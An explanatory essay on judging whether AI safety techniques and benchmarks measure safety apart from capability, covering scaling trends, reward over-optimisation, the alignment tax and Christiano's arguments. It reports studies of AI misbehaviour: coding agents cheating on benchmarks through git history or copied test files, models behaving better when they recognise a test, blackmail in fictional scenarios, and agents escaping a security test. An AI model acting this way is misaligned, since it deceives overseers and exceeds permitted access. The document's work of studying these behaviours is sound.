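
The tables in *Safetywashing* give no margins of error. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 40% measured on 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about zero to nearly 70%. The 78.7% for MT-Bench is compatible with a true value from about 57% to 90%. The highest correlations are therefore well above the 40% line, but the line can't separate benchmarks that fall near it. The models also weren't independent, since eight of the 26 belonged to the Qwen-1.5 family. Leaving out margins of error is common. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

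More recent work shows how much the choice of models can matter. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues asked a question similar to the one in the 2024 analysis, but about four benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. They tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with MMLU and GPQA.

In R-Judge, one of the benchmarks Wang and colleagues used, a model reads records of what an agent did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Specificity, the share of safe records that a model correctly labels safe, had an 85% correlation with MMLU across their first nine models, which would make it look like a pure capability measure. Across 20 models, the correlation was 16%. Two other safety benchmarks seemed to conflict, with a correlation of −64% across seven models, but across 18 models it was 2%. When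 the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

The scoring rule also affected the correlation with capability. On the same 20 models, R-Judge's official score, F1, had a 76% correlation with MMLU, compared with 16% for specificity. F1 combines how many unsafe records a model identifies with how often it is right when it calls a record unsafe, and gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues scored. They found a different flaw in AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much they complete. An agent that tries to do harm and fails counts as safe, so a less capable agent can get a higher safety score.

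They also placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among the first 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse, with a correlation of −44%, but across 40 models the correlation was only −16%. The margin of error on the change includes zero, so the change may be chance, and they don't claim that newer models are different. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 safety benchmarks for AI agents and notes preliminary evidence from several that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more.

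Wang and colleagues also compared models from the same developer and found that the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. It averaged −14% for the blackmail scenarios and 26% for resistance to attacks that try to talk a model out of refusing. Models from different developers could have similar capability but quite different safety scores. Wang and colleagues describe these analyses as exploratory, and each developer contributed few models. But the pattern suggests that how a company trains its models strongly influences their safety scores, in addition to any influence of capability.

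A correlation between capability and safety scores across models is hard to interpret. If the richest companies train the most capable models and also spend the most on safety training, the two scores will rise together even if greater capability does nothing for safety. A high correlation would then partly reflect successful safety work.

### Measuring one model before and after

The capabilities correlation measures how closely a benchmark's scores track general capability across models. It doesn't measure how a particular technique changes a particular model. To find that out, researchers have to measure the model's safety and general capability before and after applying the technique.

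Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend checking whether safety scores rise with general capability, and illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing inputs unlike those a model was trained on. For example, an image classifier trained only on animals should flag a picture of a lorry. A common safety metric is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen anomaly a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen normal input, so 50% is no better than guessing. Hendrycks and Mazeika plotted anomaly detection performance against accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary models with higher accuracy were also better at detecting anomalies. One method that raised accuracy also improved detection, but only by about as much as the trend among ordinary models would predict. Other methods improved detection by more than the trend would predict, with little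 change in accuracy.

The plot suggests a simple calculation. If safety rises by *s* points for each point of capability among ordinary models, then

differential gain = change in safety − *s* × (change in capability)

Suppose that five ordinary models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and safety scores of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The two rankings are identical, so the capabilities correlation is 100%, and *s* is 1. A developer takes the middle model and tries two ways of improving it:

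| | Capability | Safety | Safety expected at that capability | Differential gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 50 | 50 | – |
| After extra pretraining | 70 | 61 | 60 | 1 |
| After honesty training | 61 | 62 | 51 | 11 |

Extra pretraining and honesty training lead to almost the same safety score. The increase in capability predicts nearly all of the gain from extra pretraining but almost none of the gain from honesty training. The benchmark itself is perfectly correlated with capability.

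If every developer then adopted the honesty training, and it worked equally well on all five models, every safety score would rise by 12 points and every capability score by one. The order of the models would stay the same, and the correlation would still be 100%. Someone who looked only at the correlation would miss this large improvement in safety.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a large gain in capability. Suppose safety scores on another benchmark don't rise with capability, so the correlation and *s* are both 0. If a technique adds 12 points of safety and 10 of capability, the differential gain is the full 12 points, even though the technique has a large capability externality. Researchers therefore need to report the change in capability separately.

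Ren and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing the Brier score, that holding the model constant can solve the problem, but they object that people don't keep to such rules. Early research on whether image models can cope with blurred or noisy pictures used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them. Once a benchmark that correlates with capability becomes popular, Ren and colleagues expect developers to improve their scores in the easiest way, by making models more capable. They prefer benchmarks that control for capability by design, as the RMS calibration error does. In the version of their paper published at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, they say that safety research should prioritise metrics that aren't highly correlated with scale.

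This advice is sensible for designing benchmarks that companies will quote in their announcements, but it goes too far as a rule for choosing techniques, because it would count against the honesty training in the example. Rejecting that training on these grounds would be fair only if ordinary progress would raise safety by the same amount soon enough without it.

A similar check uses a single model to test the benchmark itself. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model different personality traits and seeing which scores change. If a safety score changes while the MMLU score stays the same, the benchmark is probably measuring something besides general capability, even if the two scores correlate across models.

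Comparing a model's capability scores before and after applying a technique can miss capability gains. MMLU and GPQA test what a model knows, but Wang and colleagues point out that they don't test planning or tool use. A technique could leave both scores unchanged and still make a model much better at long tasks. The choice of training data can also hide an effect. A researcher who used human feedback only to teach refusals might find no change in capability, although the same method would make the model better at programming if the feedback were about code. Hendrycks and Mazeika rightly ask whether a method "can be used to increase general capabilities", not just whether it did so in the experiment at hand, but one experiment can't settle that question.

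### A risk questionnaire

For effects that are hard to measure, Hendrycks and Mazeika provide the X-Risk Sheet ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), a questionnaire that researchers can fill in about their own work. In one part, researchers describe how the work might make advanced AI safer, how fragile its results are and how much it relies on human judgement. In another, they describe the balance between safety and capability, including how the work might bring dangerous AI closer.

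*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually treats all feedback as equally reliable, although one person may be a good judge of medicine and another of computer code. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers, each reliable on a different part of a task, and compared choosing a teacher at random with choosing the most expert one for each question. On a task in which a simulated figure learns to walk, choosing the expert raised the average reward from 259 to 890. On a pole-balancing task, it raised the average from 396 to 756, though those results varied widely between runs.

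Daniels-Koch and Freedman were asked how better learning from feedback would improve safety more than capability. They answered that it should help AI catch up on tasks whose goals are hard to specify, such as alignment research, relative to tasks whose goals are easy to specify, such as maximising clicks. They added that this outcome was uncertain, and cited Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view.

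They were more specific about how the work could cause harm. They wrote that training on human feedback had already produced remarkable improvements in language models, so improving the method further might bring dangerous AI closer. It might also let more people build models for harmful purposes, by reducing the expertise needed to train one. They accepted that the work could make AI agents more helpful and better at research and at making sequences of decisions, but said it did not directly advance any applied task, because the experiments were small and mainly demonstrated a problem.

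On balance, they expected improvements in this kind of training to reduce existential risk, but they weren't sure. They also thought the details of their project were unlikely to change the mind of anyone who already had a strong view about human feedback.

On the form, the researchers candidly described two ways the project could cause harm that the experiments could not have revealed. But the form requires explanations, not estimates, so it gives no way to weigh the alignment research that might benefit against the time that might be lost. The experiments couldn't provide those estimates either, because they measured only how well a simulated agent did its task and produced no separate safety score to compare with capability. The researchers therefore based their judgment that the project was probably good for safety almost entirely on what they already believed about learning from human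 feedback.

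## Whether the problem worsens, persists or disappears as models improve

A high capabilities correlation shows that more capable models tend to be safer, but not that the safety problem is going away. Suppose five models, from least to most capable, fail a safety test 30%, 29.8%, 29.6%, 29.4% and 29.2% of the time. The correlation is 100%, yet the problem has hardly changed. To find out whether the problem will still matter in future models, researchers have to look at how the failure rate changes as models improve.

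The argument for choosing research problems this way has three premises:

1. If ordinary progress will remove a problem, safety research on it adds little.
2. If the problem will persist or worsen, research on it is more likely to make AI safer than it would have become anyway.
3. Researchers can tell which problems will go away from how they have changed so far.

This applies the standard of differential safety progress, which Ren and colleagues also adopt, to the choice of problems.

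The first premise doesn't account for how long the failure would last. If a failure does 10 units of harm a year and ordinary progress would end it in five years, research that ends it in two prevents 30 units of harm. How much that matters depends on the failure. "Ordinary progress" is also ambiguous, because it might include the work of the researchers being judged. If a problem shrinks every year because a hundred people are working on it, the decline is not a reason for them to stop.

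The second premise is reasonable only because it is qualified by "more likely". A problem may persist because nobody knows how to solve it, in which case more research may achieve nothing. Solving a persistent problem may also have a capability externality. For example, a coding agent that stopped faking its test results would be more useful to customers. If a problem persists as models improve, there is one less reason to think research on it is redundant, but researchers still have to check how their own technique affects safety and capability.

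The third premise is an empirical claim, and past predictions of this kind have sometimes failed quickly.

### Four patterns

As capability increases and everything else stays fixed, a problem disappears if its failure rate falls towards zero. It persists if the rate stays level, or stops falling while it is still too high. It worsens if the rate rises, which researchers call inverse scaling. The rate can also rise and then fall. Researchers call this U-shaped scaling because they usually plot accuracy, which falls and then rises.

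A falling failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) points out that people give more capable models more consequential tasks. A model that fails once in 100 tasks fails 10 times if it does 1,000 tasks. If its successor fails once in 1,000 tasks but does 100,000, it fails 100 times, perhaps with more at stake each time.

### Inverse scaling and recovery

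The 2022 Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for tasks that larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes how the entries were judged. Entrants submitted at least 300 examples of a task and a graph of results for OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The organisers then tested the task on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, in case the result was specific to GPT-3. They also paid people to check the answers, because a true-or-false quiz with its answers switched would make larger models score worse simply because they knew more of the true answers. They received 99 entries and awarded 11 third prizes, but no entry met the criteria for a second or grand prize.

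McKenzie and colleagues suggest four reasons why larger models may do worse on some tasks. The models may rely more on memorised text than on the instructions in the prompt, imitate common mistakes in human writing, or do an easier task that resembles the real one. Correct examples in the prompt may also mislead them. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, the prompt describes several bets in which good odds paid off and bad odds didn't. The model then has to judge a bet whose result went against the odds.

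Soon afterwards, Google researchers repeated the tests on larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, used four sizes of Google's PaLM model, from 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The largest had used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. On six of the 11 tasks, accuracy now fell and then rose. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and one improved throughout. Four of the tasks illustrate the range, with accuracy in per cent:

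| Task | What the model has to do | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetitive Algebra | Work out a sum instead of copying the previous answer | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds instead of its result | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without correcting its mistakes | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a familiar symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

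Wei and colleagues suggest an explanation but didn't test it. Each task may contain an easier "distractor" task, such as noticing whether a bet won. The smallest models can't do either task, so they score about as well as guessing. Medium-sized models do the easier task and get the answer wrong, while the largest models can ignore it and do the real task.

The researchers warn that recovery doesn't mean the problem is solved. On Resisting Correction, the largest model still did worse than the smallest. The trend also depends on the prompt. When the researchers included one worked example, all four remaining inverse scaling tasks became U-shaped or flat. Accuracy on Redefine then stayed between 64.8% and 69.1% at every model size.

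Performance can also improve with model size and then deteriorate, as McKenzie and colleagues found on Prompt Injection, a task in which the model should ignore an instruction planted in its input. TruthfulQA showed the opposite pattern. It was an early example of inverse scaling, with larger models performing worse, but the trend became U-shaped as performance recovered at greater sizes. By 2024, its multiple-choice version was among the safety benchmarks that tracked capability most closely. The early decline was real, but anyone who chose truthfulness as a research problem because of it would have been wrong to expect it to continue.

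Inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones, still occurs. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports it on 3.9% to 11.3% of the problems in several standard benchmarks, using models with up to 405 billion parameters. Part of this may be chance, since a search through enough problems will find some that smaller models happen to do better. A trend among small models is weak evidence about whether a safety problem will last, and even about whether it will get better or worse as models improve.

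### Reward models that training can exploit

For RLHF, the answer depends on which part of the system improves. The reward model copies people's judgement imperfectly, and a model trained against it for long enough learns to exploit the imperfections. The trained model's score keeps rising while the quality people wanted falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it without paying people for every judgement. They let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people, and used its verdicts to train reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion. Then they optimised a chatbot against each small reward model and checked the results with the gold one. One method was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the small reward model scored highest. With this method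 the gold score, *R*, followed the curve

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the optimisation has moved the chatbot's answers from where they started. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance, the KL divergence.) The constant *α* is the rate of improvement at the start, and *β* is how quickly the reward model's errors eat into it. The curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.2, the gold score rises to 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, and by *d* = 5 the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with *β* log *d* in place of *βd*.

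Larger reward models allowed higher gold scores, but enlarging the chatbot made little difference to the over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the small reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. Two chatbot sizes are too few to establish a trend, but over-optimisation seems to shrink as the reward model grows and persist as the chatbot grows. A company that built a much larger chatbot but kept its old reward model would still have the problem.

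More feedback helps, though slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), achievable performance grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, further optimisation brings no more benefit. Doubling the performance that the data allows means quadrupling log *M*. Taken literally, this would turn 1,000 comparisons into 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The formula fitted experiments with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters very well, but nobody has tested it over a range like that.

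A larger reward model doesn't always resist exploitation better. *HARVE* (2026) compares eight openly available reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to win undeserved credit. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of trick than several smaller ones, including one with about 3 billion. These models came from different developers, so their training differed as well as their size. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents the same problem in models trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

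Even a test of the reward model can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to choose the better of two stories. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on a fixed set of stories. But when the researchers used the judges to train story-writing models, the judges that answered immediately produced better writers in seven of eight matched comparisons. In one comparison, the writer trained with the reasoning judge reached a quality rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained with the immediate-answer judge peaked at 961. The ratings came from a larger AI judge, and the two kinds of judge were trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, accuracy on the fixed set alone would have suggested that the reasoning judges were closer to solving the problem.

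### Capability or developers' effort

Experiments on resistance to attack come closer to isolating the effect of model size. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models of many sizes from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on the same 20,000 examples of a simple task, such as recognising spam. They then added text to the input to try to make the model give the wrong answer. They counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that a weak model's ordinary mistakes weren't counted as successful attacks.

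Among models without safety training, larger ones resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack worked almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it worked more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, which had already had safety training, larger ones were consistently better at refusing harmful requests under attack.

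Howe and colleagues also trained models of different sizes on attacked inputs, a form of safety training. Larger models learned more from each example. Capability and safety training can therefore strengthen each other, so a trend that includes both is hard to interpret.

Successive commercial models are the usual example. A company's new model is normally more capable than its last one and has also had newer safety training. Suppose that two problems have these invented failure rates:

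| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old safety training | 40% | 40% |
| New model, old safety training | 60% | 16% |
| Old model, new safety training | 20% | 36% |
| New model, new safety training | 15% | 15% |

The company sells only the models in the first and last rows, so its customers see both problems fall from 40% to 15%. But greater capability made problem A worse, and the new safety training more than reversed the increase. Greater capability solved most of problem B by itself. If safety researchers had dropped both problems because they seemed to be going away, the new model would have failed 60% of the time on A and 16% on B.

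Recent measurements of reward hacking, in which a model gets credit without doing the task as intended, show how much this matters. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) audited 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks. In one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, agents could find the official solution to many of the coding tasks in the software's git history, the stored record of changes to its code. The audit counted an attempt as cheating only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used such a shortcut to get credit.

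On SWE-Bench Pro tasks that all the compared models passed, the cheating rate rose from 24% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 to 73% for its Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who looked only at models up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have concluded that the problem was getting rapidly worse, although it nearly disappeared in the later models.

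Only a small part of the fall in cheating by Anthropic's models comes from how Luo and colleagues counted. They left out failed tasks, and a model that stops cheating may fail a task. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. Of the 24 tasks Fable 5 cheated on, Fable 5.1 therefore passed at least 20 without confirmed cheating.

The fall in cheating could be due to greater skill, to training against cheating, or to test conditions in which the newest models couldn't reach the git history. Luo and colleagues don't credit better alignment, because the conditions weren't the same for every model. They are right to be cautious, since most of the fall was in cheating through git history, which a change in access would affect.

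Other benchmarks show different trends. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents can see only some of the tests their program must pass. The gap between scores on visible and hidden tests is smaller for more capable models, but even the strongest still show one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), cheating also falls with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but on ambiguous problems OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheat more. The paper doesn't rule out that cheating is only moving to harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports cheating rates from zero for two Anthropic models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 games with deliberate loopholes, finds that a model's cheating rate in one setting doesn't predict its rate in another.

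All of these comparisons mix the effects of capability with those of developers' choices. So do the comparisons with earlier models in system cards, the reports that companies publish about the safety of new models. A lower rate of misbehaviour in a system card is evidence that the new model did better on the company's tests, but it can't by itself show whether the next model would also improve if the company stopped working on the problem.

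A clean comparison would use several sizes of one model family, trained on the same data and given the same tasks, tools, internet access and number of attempts. The researchers would train every size both with and without the safety method to fill in all four rows of the table. They would also have to decide what "the same safety training" means, because Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach a given level of protection. A larger model therefore looks better if every size gets the same number of examples, and worse if every size gets the same amount of computation. Outsiders can run such experiments on open models, but only the developers of the leading commercial models have the versions needed to test those.

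The mixed trend still helps someone decide whether to join the effort, because the baseline for that decision should include the safety training that companies would do anyway.

### Models that recognise a test

A measured failure rate can also fall because models have learned to tell tests from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Suppose an old model and a new one both misbehave in 10% of real cases, but the new one recognises half of the tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its measured rate will be 5%, so the problem will seem to have halved.

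If evaluation awareness rises steadily with capability, this error will grow too. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) claims such a trend across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. The method was to look for a pattern in a model's internal activity that differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, then measure how well that pattern separated new prompts. It separated them better in larger models. The main analysis excluded Alibaba's Qwen models because their results looked anomalous and the models might have seen test material in training.

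In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) used a similar method on 11 models, with more sizes from some families, and found no general pattern as models grew. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen 2.5 scores rose from 0.711 at the smallest size to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, fell to 0.690 at 7 billion, then partly recovered. Gemma 2 scores fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as the models grew. Manek checked for signs that the Qwen models had memorised the test material and found none.

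A model may also contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. When Manek asked the models directly whether a prompt was a test, the smallest Gemma 2 model was right 77% of the time and the largest about half the time, which is no better than guessing. These are all fairly small open models, so neither result is strong evidence about the leading systems. Together they give reason to doubt any smooth curve drawn through a few model sizes from several model families.

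### Problems solved too late

Ordinary progress may remove a problem only after models have become dangerous. Suppose a failure rate halves with each generation, from 16% to 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, and that people can rely on a model safely only at 1%. If models become capable of causing a catastrophe in the third generation, when the rate is 4%, it reaches 1% two generations too late. A technique that divides the rate by four would bring it to 1% in time. By the scaling test, this problem counts as one that disappears, but rejecting the technique for that reason would be a serious mistake.

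Models might learn to resist attacks only after they are capable enough to cause serious harm. At every model size Howe and colleagues tested, attacks succeeded more often when both attackers and defenders doubled their computation. The attackers' advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers think defenders could eventually get ahead if the trend continued. But models might be able to help someone build a biological weapon long before then.

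U-shaped scaling poses a similar danger in the middle of the curve, where performance is lowest. PaLM did worst on the Hindsight Neglect task at 8 billion parameters. If a dangerous ability first appeared in models at the bottom of such a curve, people would have to deal with those models before larger ones that perform better.

### Problems that appear only in capable models

A failure rate near zero may mean only that today's models aren't able to fail in that way. GPT-5.1 cheated on two of 104 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 71 of the same 104. GPT-5.1 had shown no confirmed cheating on 70 of those 71, so a researcher who tested only that model might have dismissed the problem. Luo and colleagues conclude that newer models were exploiting opportunities that older ones hadn't reached.

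Researchers can sometimes study such problems early by building an artificial version. Gao and colleagues did this by replacing people with a gold reward model, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* deliberately includes loopholes in its games. But the artificial version may differ from the real problem in important ways. Waiting for more capable models gives better evidence but leaves less time to use it. Researchers can't use the scaling test to choose between these approaches, because there is no trend to measure yet.

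### Knowing what people want and doing it

Greater capability usually helps a model understand what people want, but the model may not act accordingly. Benchmark correlations from 2024 suggested that more capable models were better at recognising moral norms, yet flattered users more and behaved more harmfully in text adventure games. A researcher who tested only their moral knowledge would have thought the problem was disappearing.

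Hägele and colleagues provide a way to separate some of these errors. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same when the model repeats a task, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, its error is 0.40 and its incoherence is 25%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 0.06 and a variance of 0.04, its error is 0.10 and its incoherence is 40%. The larger model has much less of both kinds of error, but a larger share of its remaining error varies between attempts.

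In Qwen3 models, Hägele and colleagues found that incoherence fell with size on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias fell faster than variance. They infer that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it steadily. They therefore expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

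The researchers acknowledge that this reassurance doesn't apply when training rewards something other than what people intended. Their tasks had known correct answers, and training rewarded roughly the intended behavior. The gap between the training goal and the intended goal is a third source of error, and capability doesn't reduce it. As the other errors shrink, this one could become the largest, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong goal more reliably.

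The coding agents that cheated may be an early example. In one case that Luo and colleagues describe, an agent that had to write tests for a piece of software fetched the original test file from the internet, asking for the "verbatim" source, and copied details from it. Better understanding of the task would not have prevented this. But larger models learned to resist attacks from fewer examples, and if they learn honest habits the same way, the behaviour might become easier to correct. Developers could then quickly fix a problem that persists under ordinary training, once they had a reason to work on it.

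## Whether the technique makes AI products more useful

A company's usual reason to fix a fault in a model is that customers dislike it. Some critics of dual-use research therefore treat commercial usefulness as a warning sign: if companies would pay for a technique, safety researchers should leave it to them. Usefulness does no harm in itself, so this test is only a proxy for other things that may come with it. It mixes three claims:

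1. Investment: a useful technique brings in customers and investors, whose money speeds up AI.
2. Replacement: companies would develop a useful technique anyway, so safety researchers add little by working on it.
3. Adoption: developers put useful techniques into their products, whereas a safer method that nobody uses prevents no harm.

Investment and replacement are reasons not to work on a useful technique, while adoption is a reason to do so. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a blog post written mainly for people who work on capability, encourages them to take up alignment partly because it can "enable the launch of products". Someone worried about how fast AI is advancing could give the same reason for not working on alignment.

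The investment and replacement claims also weaken each other. Suppose a technique earns the industry enough money to make progress 1% faster, and a rival would have found it two years later. The researchers who found it first are then responsible for two years of slightly faster progress, which brings dangerous AI forward by about a week, and for two years of safer models. If the rival was only a month behind, both effects are a twenty-fourth as large. A critic therefore can't say that the researchers changed nothing and also blame them for the whole acceleration. The replacement claim still matters, because the researchers could have spent their time on something no company would do.

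Commercial usefulness also differs from general capability. Paul Christiano complains that people in AI safety often use "capabilities" to mean anything that makes AI more valuable in the short term. One of his opponents agrees that usefulness and capability differ. For example, training an image classifier to resist deliberate attacks tends to make it less accurate on ordinary photographs. A security firm might still pay for the more resistant classifier, so the technique could be useful without having a capability externality.

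### Removing a barrier to sale

According to the investment claim, a technique can speed up AI development without adding to what a model can do. Companies hold back products that fail too often, and Christiano himself says that unreliability and confidently stated falsehoods keep AI out of many applications. A technique that fixes such a fault turns a laboratory model into a product, and the sales help pay for a more capable successor. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* similarly lists safety work among the preparations for releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, including training to respect safety restrictions, protections against misuse and closer monitoring.

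The argument is more worrying if the fix is only partial. One contributor to an online forum points out that a company bears only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it will accept more risk than everyone else wants. Suppose a company releases any system that it thinks has less than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its new system has an 8% chance, so it stays in the laboratory. Safety researchers cut the risk to 4%, and the company releases the system. If a system in the laboratory is harmless, their work has raised the risk from zero to 4%. If the company would have released the system anyway, their work has halved the risk. When the chance of release without the research is *q*, the expected risk without it is 8*q*%, so the research helps only if *q* is above one half.

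An AI system can do harm while it is still in the laboratory, which somewhat strengthens the case for the research. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

It is uncertain how much removing such barriers speeds up AI progress. The opponent who gave the example of image classifiers accepts that safety helps sell products, but thinks the effect is very small compared with that of working directly on capability. He adds that a rule against any acceleration would forbid too much, because even public discussion of extinction draws attention, and perhaps investment, to AI. Christiano roughly estimates that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and took no care to avoid helping capability, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%. At 1%, ten years of progress would take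 about five weeks less.

Christiano presents this estimate as a starting guess, to be revised for each case. It rests mainly on how much research labour adds to progress, given that researchers partly hinder each other's work and that progress also depends on computing hardware. The barrier argument concerns the money that a successful product attracts, which could be far out of proportion to the labour that went into it. People still dispute, for instance, how much investment ChatGPT brought into AI and how much of that was due to RLHF. The estimate is a good answer to the claim that safety researchers as a group are driving AI progress, but a weaker answer to the claim that a particular technique opened a market.

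### Christiano's tax-code analogy

Christiano also thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by declining to make it better at doing what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. He says that might suit someone who only wants lower taxes, but it is probably a bad way to reduce the social cost of taxes.

The waste from a tax includes the hours people spend on forms and the sensible things they don't do because of the tax. If a clumsy tax code wastes 30 cents for every dollar it raises and a good one wastes 10, keeping the clumsy code reduces total waste only if it raises less than a third as much money. Similarly, if AI products do three times as much harm per use without an alignment technique, withholding it reduces total harm only if people then use less than a third as much AI. They may cut back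 much less than that. Christiano expects that companies denied RLHF would fix most of the same faults with cruder methods and keep selling their products.

The analogy works well for harms that grow with use, such as bad advice or biased decisions, but less well for a single irreversible catastrophe. The chance of such a catastrophe may depend on how much researchers have learned by the time dangerous AI arrives, so delay has a benefit that a year of painful taxes does not. Christiano allows that the strategy might make sense for someone who just wants lower taxes, and a person who sees the danger this way is in a similar position.

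Taxpayers resist a clumsy tax code because it is wasteful, and that waste is what a reformer wants to remove. Customers, by contrast, resist a bad AI product because it writes broken code or ignores instructions, but they may never see the worst danger. A technique could fix the faults that were holding back sales without reducing that danger.

Finally, unlike a lobbyist who stops other people from improving the tax code, a researcher who chooses another project doesn't stop anyone. The comparison is therefore fairer when applied to a rule for the whole field than to one person's choice of project. Christiano is thinking of the whole field, and fears that alignment researchers who avoided everything useful might end up doing no engineering and be bad at putting their own methods into practice when it mattered. That is a strong objection to a general ban on useful work, but it doesn't help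 a particular researcher choose among useful projects.

### The alignment tax

The adoption claim depends on the alignment tax, which is what a developer gives up in performance, money or time by using the safer method. If a model would earn $100 million a year and a safer version would earn $97 million, the tax is $3 million a year. A company that cares only about profit will pay it if lawsuits, fines or a damaged reputation would cost more.

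Some safer methods have a negative tax. If the safer version of a product would earn $104 million instead of $100 million, the company gains $4 million by using the method, and its competitors have to copy it or lose customers. A technique with a negative tax can therefore spread quickly without regulation, enforcement or international agreement. If the tax is positive, a company that uses the method loses business to those that don't, and may give up the method or shrink.

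A method can have a negative tax when a company uses a little of it and a positive one when it uses a lot. In this invented example, a company can choose how strictly to apply a safety method:

| Strictness | Yearly profit | Chance of a serious accident |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100m | 8% |
| Light | $104m | 5% |
| Medium | $101m | 3% |
| Heavy | $94m | 1% |

The company will choose the light version. The medium version also earns more than no method at all, but switching to it from the light version would cost $3 million a year. Competition therefore reduces the risk from 8% to 5%, but no further. Reducing it to 3% or 1% requires making accidents more expensive for the company or making the strict version cheaper to use. Lowering the cost of the strict version is a good target for safety research because it would lead companies to choose stricter versions.

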